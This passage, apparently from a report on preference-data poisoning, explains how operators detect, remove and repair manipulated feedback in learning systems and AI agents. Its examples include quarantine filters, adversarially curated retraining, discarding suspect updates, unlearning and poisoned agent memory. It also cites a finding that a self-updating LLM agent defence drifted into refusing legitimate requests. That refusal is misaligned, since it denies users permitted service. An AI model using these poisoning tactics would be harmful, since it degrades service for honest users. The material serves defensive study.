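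Human reviewers can release many of the honest users wrongly held, but they may make some of the same mistakes as the filter. In the example above, suppose they clear 95% of the ordinary honest accounts in quarantine but only 80% of the unusual ones, which also look odd to a human. The number of honest people still in quarantine falls from 1,980 to about 262. Review helps both groups, but the unusual tenth now makes up 83% of the honest people still held, up from 55%.

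Appeals are an incomplete check on accuracy. Independent experts told Facebook in 2019 that the rate of successful appeals should not be the only public measure of accuracy, according to the DSA Observatory's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*. Appeals are even less useful for quarantined feedback, because people may never learn that their clicks no longer count and so would not know to appeal.

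According to the European Commission, the European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to report the accuracy and error rate of their automated moderation. A single rate for a whole service would still not show the difference between 1% and 11%. Automated decisions can also affect many people quickly. In the first half of 2025, Google Maps received 935,387 notices of allegedly illegal content from the EU, according to Google's *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025). It processed 616,632 of them without human involvement, and the median time to act was under a day. Nearly all the notices alleged defamation, but the counts don't show how many concerned customer reviews.

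An operator can measure false positives by group more directly. It can confirm that, say, 500 accounts from each group are genuine, using evidence unrelated to the filter, such as purchase records or interviews, and then run the filter on them. At the rates in the example, the filter would flag about 55 of the unusual accounts and 5 of the others. The operator could then relax the filter for the unusual group, though manipulators might respond by imitating that group.

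### What removal costs, and what it leaves behind

Once the operator is confident that an account is fake, it can permanently remove the account's signals, but if it delays, the next training run could still use them. Removing honest users' signals by mistake deprives everyone of useful data. This may have happened when Shrestha and colleagues removed suspected spammers from Amazon reviews and some predictions got worse.

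Even when a removal is correct, an operator can mistake the harm from missing data for harm from the attack. Malkani separated the two by comparing three training runs in which the same hospital behaved honestly, was absent, or sent false updates. The changes below are in percentage points of accuracy.

| Attacker and rule | Change from losing its honest data | Further change from its false updates |
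|---|---|---|
| Largest heart hospital, median | −19.1 | +0.3 |
| Largest skin centre, median | −7.5 | −3.8 |
| Largest skin centre, median weighted by data | −11.4 | −25.1 |

In the first row, the median rule blocked the attack almost perfectly. An operator who saw only the total fall of about 19 points might have scrapped a defence that worked. Fake accounts contain no honest data that could be lost, but the same calculation applies when a manipulator takes over genuine accounts.

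After an account is deleted, its influence can remain in a model's weights, in lessons that an agent drew from it, and in ratings that honest people gave after seeing manipulated predictions. Those ratings are sincere, so a search for fake accounts won't find them. The filter in the example also missed 100 fake accounts, which are probably the ones that look most like honest users.

### What happens over repeated retraining

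The effect can also persist because a model trains on its own earlier outputs. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, studied this cycle. In each round, a model generates many outputs, users choose the ones they prefer, and the developer retrains the model on those choices. Some of the users choose dishonestly. If c is the contamination rate and users choose from a very large number of outputs, the share of each kind of output changes as follows:

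new share = old share × [(1 − c) × honest appeal ÷ average honest appeal + c × appeal to manipulators ÷ average appeal to manipulators]

"Appeal" measures how readily a group chooses that kind of output, and the averages cover everything the model currently produces. Suppose a model produces equal numbers of two kinds, A and B, and honest users choose A twice as readily. With no manipulators, A's share rises from 50% to 67%, then to 80%, and approaches 100%. If a fifth of the users are manipulators who choose B ten times as readily as A, A's share rises more slowly and stops at about 69%. Honest users then keep getting B about 31% of the time for as long as the manipulation lasts.

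If the manipulators then disappear, the ratio of A to B doubles each round, and A's share recovers to 82%, then 90%, then 95%. Recovery takes much longer when the preferred kind has become rare. From a share of 0.1%, A would need ten rounds to reach half. If A had vanished, it would never return, because people can choose only from what the model produces.

The formula works the same way if the fifth of users who like B are honest people with unusual tastes. Removing their signals would drive out the only kind of output they enjoy. Wei and Zhang warn that outlier filters may remove the genuine preferences of minority groups, but they did not measure how often this happens.

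Approval among honest users provably keeps rising if the manipulators' preferences correlate positively with those of honest users. If the correlation is negative, approval may fall or fluctuate. The proof assumes that every retraining finds the best possible fit to the chosen data, which real training may not do.

Wei and Zhang also ran experiments with an image generator, which produced 50,000 images per round and learned from the 25,000 that simulated users selected. All honest users ranked the ten kinds of image in the same order, starting with aeroplanes and then cars. Over ten rounds of honest choices, average approval rose steadily. When manipulators reversed a carefully selected 20% of the choices, approval fell steadily, and the model ended up producing mostly the kinds that honest users liked least. Random reversals did less harm, with approval rising slightly at first and then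 fluctuating. Image quality didn't noticeably decline, so a test for blurred or distorted pictures would not have detected the problem.

Mixing in real photographs, a common way to stabilise such models, moved the output towards the photograph collection's mix of subjects instead of restoring what users wanted. It should at least stop any kind of image in that collection from disappearing for good. Since the simulated users all had the same tastes, the experiments don't show which honest users lose most.

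### Discarding recent updates

Hu and Duan showed that recovery can't be guaranteed from a persistent campaign in one direction, but they also give a defence against occasional attacks. They assume that the attacker knows the model and the current data, and that the operator no longer has the data from earlier batches. The defence's guarantee covers linear models whose training data contain false labels, provided the correct answers never change.

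When the model suddenly changes by a large amount, the operator has difficulty telling whether a false batch is pushing a good model off course or an honest batch is correcting a damaged one. Hu and Duan's method compares the two latest updates in a way that cancels out the influence of everything before them. If the updates differ by an unusually large amount, at least one of the two batches is probably false. The operator can't tell which, so it discards both and returns to the version before them.

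In tests on two image datasets, Hu and Duan divided the data into 100 batches and manipulated ten. The method detected every attack, and accuracy stayed close to that of an unattacked model. In one test, ordinary accuracy hardly moved during the attacks, even though the detection score jumped each time. If no two attacks were consecutive, the method would discard about 20 batches, ten of them honest. Users who gave feedback just before an attack would lose their contribution.

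The theory also shows what it costs to avoid false alarms. If K of T batches are false and the operator accepts a probability ε of discarding an honest batch by mistake at some point in the whole run, the limit on the final error is proportional to:

K² ÷ (ε × T)

Reducing ε from 10% to 1% raises the limit tenfold, because the operator must ignore larger jumps. Doubling the number of attacks quadruples it. Honest preferences change in a live service, but the guarantee holds only if they stay fixed. If thousands of people from a new country join in one week, their feedback may cause the same kind of jump as an attack, and the operator would discard the feedback it needs to serve them.

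### Rollback, retraining and unlearning

An operator can repair a contaminated model by restoring an earlier version (rollback), training a new model without the signals it has identified as false (retraining), or adjusting the existing model to remove the influence of those signals (machine unlearning). According to *Delta-Influence* (2024), unlearning ideally produces a model equivalent to one retrained from scratch without those signals.

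| Repair | What honest users lose | How the damage may survive |
|---|---|---|
| Rollback | Everything the system has learned from them since the earlier version | The manipulation may have begun before that version |
| Retraining | Good service while they wait, and whatever wrongly removed users had taught the system | Missed false signals teach it the same thing again |
| Unlearning | Some accuracy on unrelated requests | The method may remove only part of the effect |

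Rollback is usually the quickest repair, as when OpenAI restored the previous version of GPT-4o in about a day, but an average can make it look like a bad choice. Suppose honest feedback improves a service by 0.02 rating points a day, and manipulation that began three days ago lowers the rating by a full point for 5% of users. The average loss from the manipulation is 0.05 points, while rolling back would lose everyone 0.06 points of improvement. An operator that looked only at averages would therefore keep the damaged version, and the 5% would continue to bear the harm. It could instead use the older version only for the affected users or the affected topic while it prepares a better repair. If it has kept the honest signals from those three days, it can train the older version on them and recover most of the 0.06 points for everyone.

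Retraining works only if the operator has identified most of the false data, as Goel and colleagues found with image classifiers. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) presents an unlearning method for cases in which the operator has identified only some of it. Unlearning with this method lowered accuracy by an average of 1.41%, compared with 5.68% for an earlier method. Even a small average fall could be serious for people whose honest data resemble the false data, because the method may erase what the model learned from both.

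Unlearning is also less predictable. *MUBox* (2025) tested it on an image classifier after an attacker had given some training images false labels. The test assumed that the operator had identified every false label. One method maintained general accuracy with 2,500 false labels but not with 5,000. The results varied with the type of attack and its settings, so a method that worked after one incident may fail after the next.

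Removing a false entry from shared memory requires no retraining, but the operator also has to delete any summaries or lessons that an agent derived from it. The operator can find these only if the system recorded where each one came from.

### Checking again by user group

Removing manipulated input can restore a model's average performance while some users still get worse service. The operator should compare each group's results with the baseline, especially for people who share the tastes, language or habits of the removed accounts. If their service is still worse, some manipulation may remain or honest data may be missing. To help tell which, the operator can restore input from some of the doubtful accounts in a private test copy of the model. If the group's results improve, the filter probably removed too much.

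Suppressed items recover slowly after the operator removes manipulated input, so declaring success too early harms users who have lost good recommendations. The operator can speed up the recovery of a hidden restaurant, for example, by showing it to a small random share of users. Those users are slightly worse off if the restaurant is bad, so the operator should spread such trials across all users.

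In *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents*, Noor and Jiang (2026) found that a defence that updates itself can start refusing legitimate requests, even without an attacker. An operator should therefore keep a set of ordinary requests from each user group and, after every change to its defences, test whether the system still accepts them. It should also relax emergency filters once an attack is over, given how much influence FUSE took away from honest participants when no malicious ones were left.

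### Keeping each user's learning separate

An operator could avoid much of this work by keeping what it learns from each user separate. A system can store separate notes for each person, or attach a small set of personal weights to a large shared model. Either approach confines a false signal to its sender's account, where the operator can delete it without affecting anyone else.

The cost is that people no longer learn from one another. Newcomers lose most, as the web-browsing tests by Hu, Zhao and colleagues suggest.

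To see who gains from separation, suppose a system estimates how much Ana likes westerns, and her individual ratings typically differ from her true average by about one star. An estimate from n of her own ratings is typically off by 1 ÷ √n stars. A shared estimate from thousands of people has almost no random error, but manipulation has inflated it by 0.3 stars.

| Ana's true liking for westerns | Error of the shared estimate | Ratings Ana needs before her own estimate is better |
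|---|---|---|
| Same as the average | 0.3 | 12 |
| Half a star below average | 0.8 | 2 |
| Half a star above average | 0.2 | 26 |

Without manipulation, someone with average tastes would never do better alone, while someone half a star from the average in either direction would need five ratings to do so. Separation therefore suits newcomers least, whatever their tastes, and suits people with unusual tastes and some rating history, unless the manipulation pushes the shared estimate towards their view.

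Learning within small groups is a compromise, but it can concentrate the damage. If an operator divides the 99,000 honest users from the filter example into 100 equal groups, each has 990. A manipulator who puts all 1,000 fake accounts into one group raises the contamination rate there from 1% to about 50% and leaves the other 99 groups untouched. The operator could prevent this by assigning new accounts to groups at random, but then the members of a group would not share tastes, and shared tastes are the main reason to learn within groups.

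A system can also rely on shared learning at first and give each person's own history more weight as it grows. Newcomers then still benefit from other people's experience, and long-standing users become harder to harm through manipulated shared learning. Newcomers remain exposed to manipulation until they build up a history, so the operator should be most careful in checking the shared signals that newcomers depend on.
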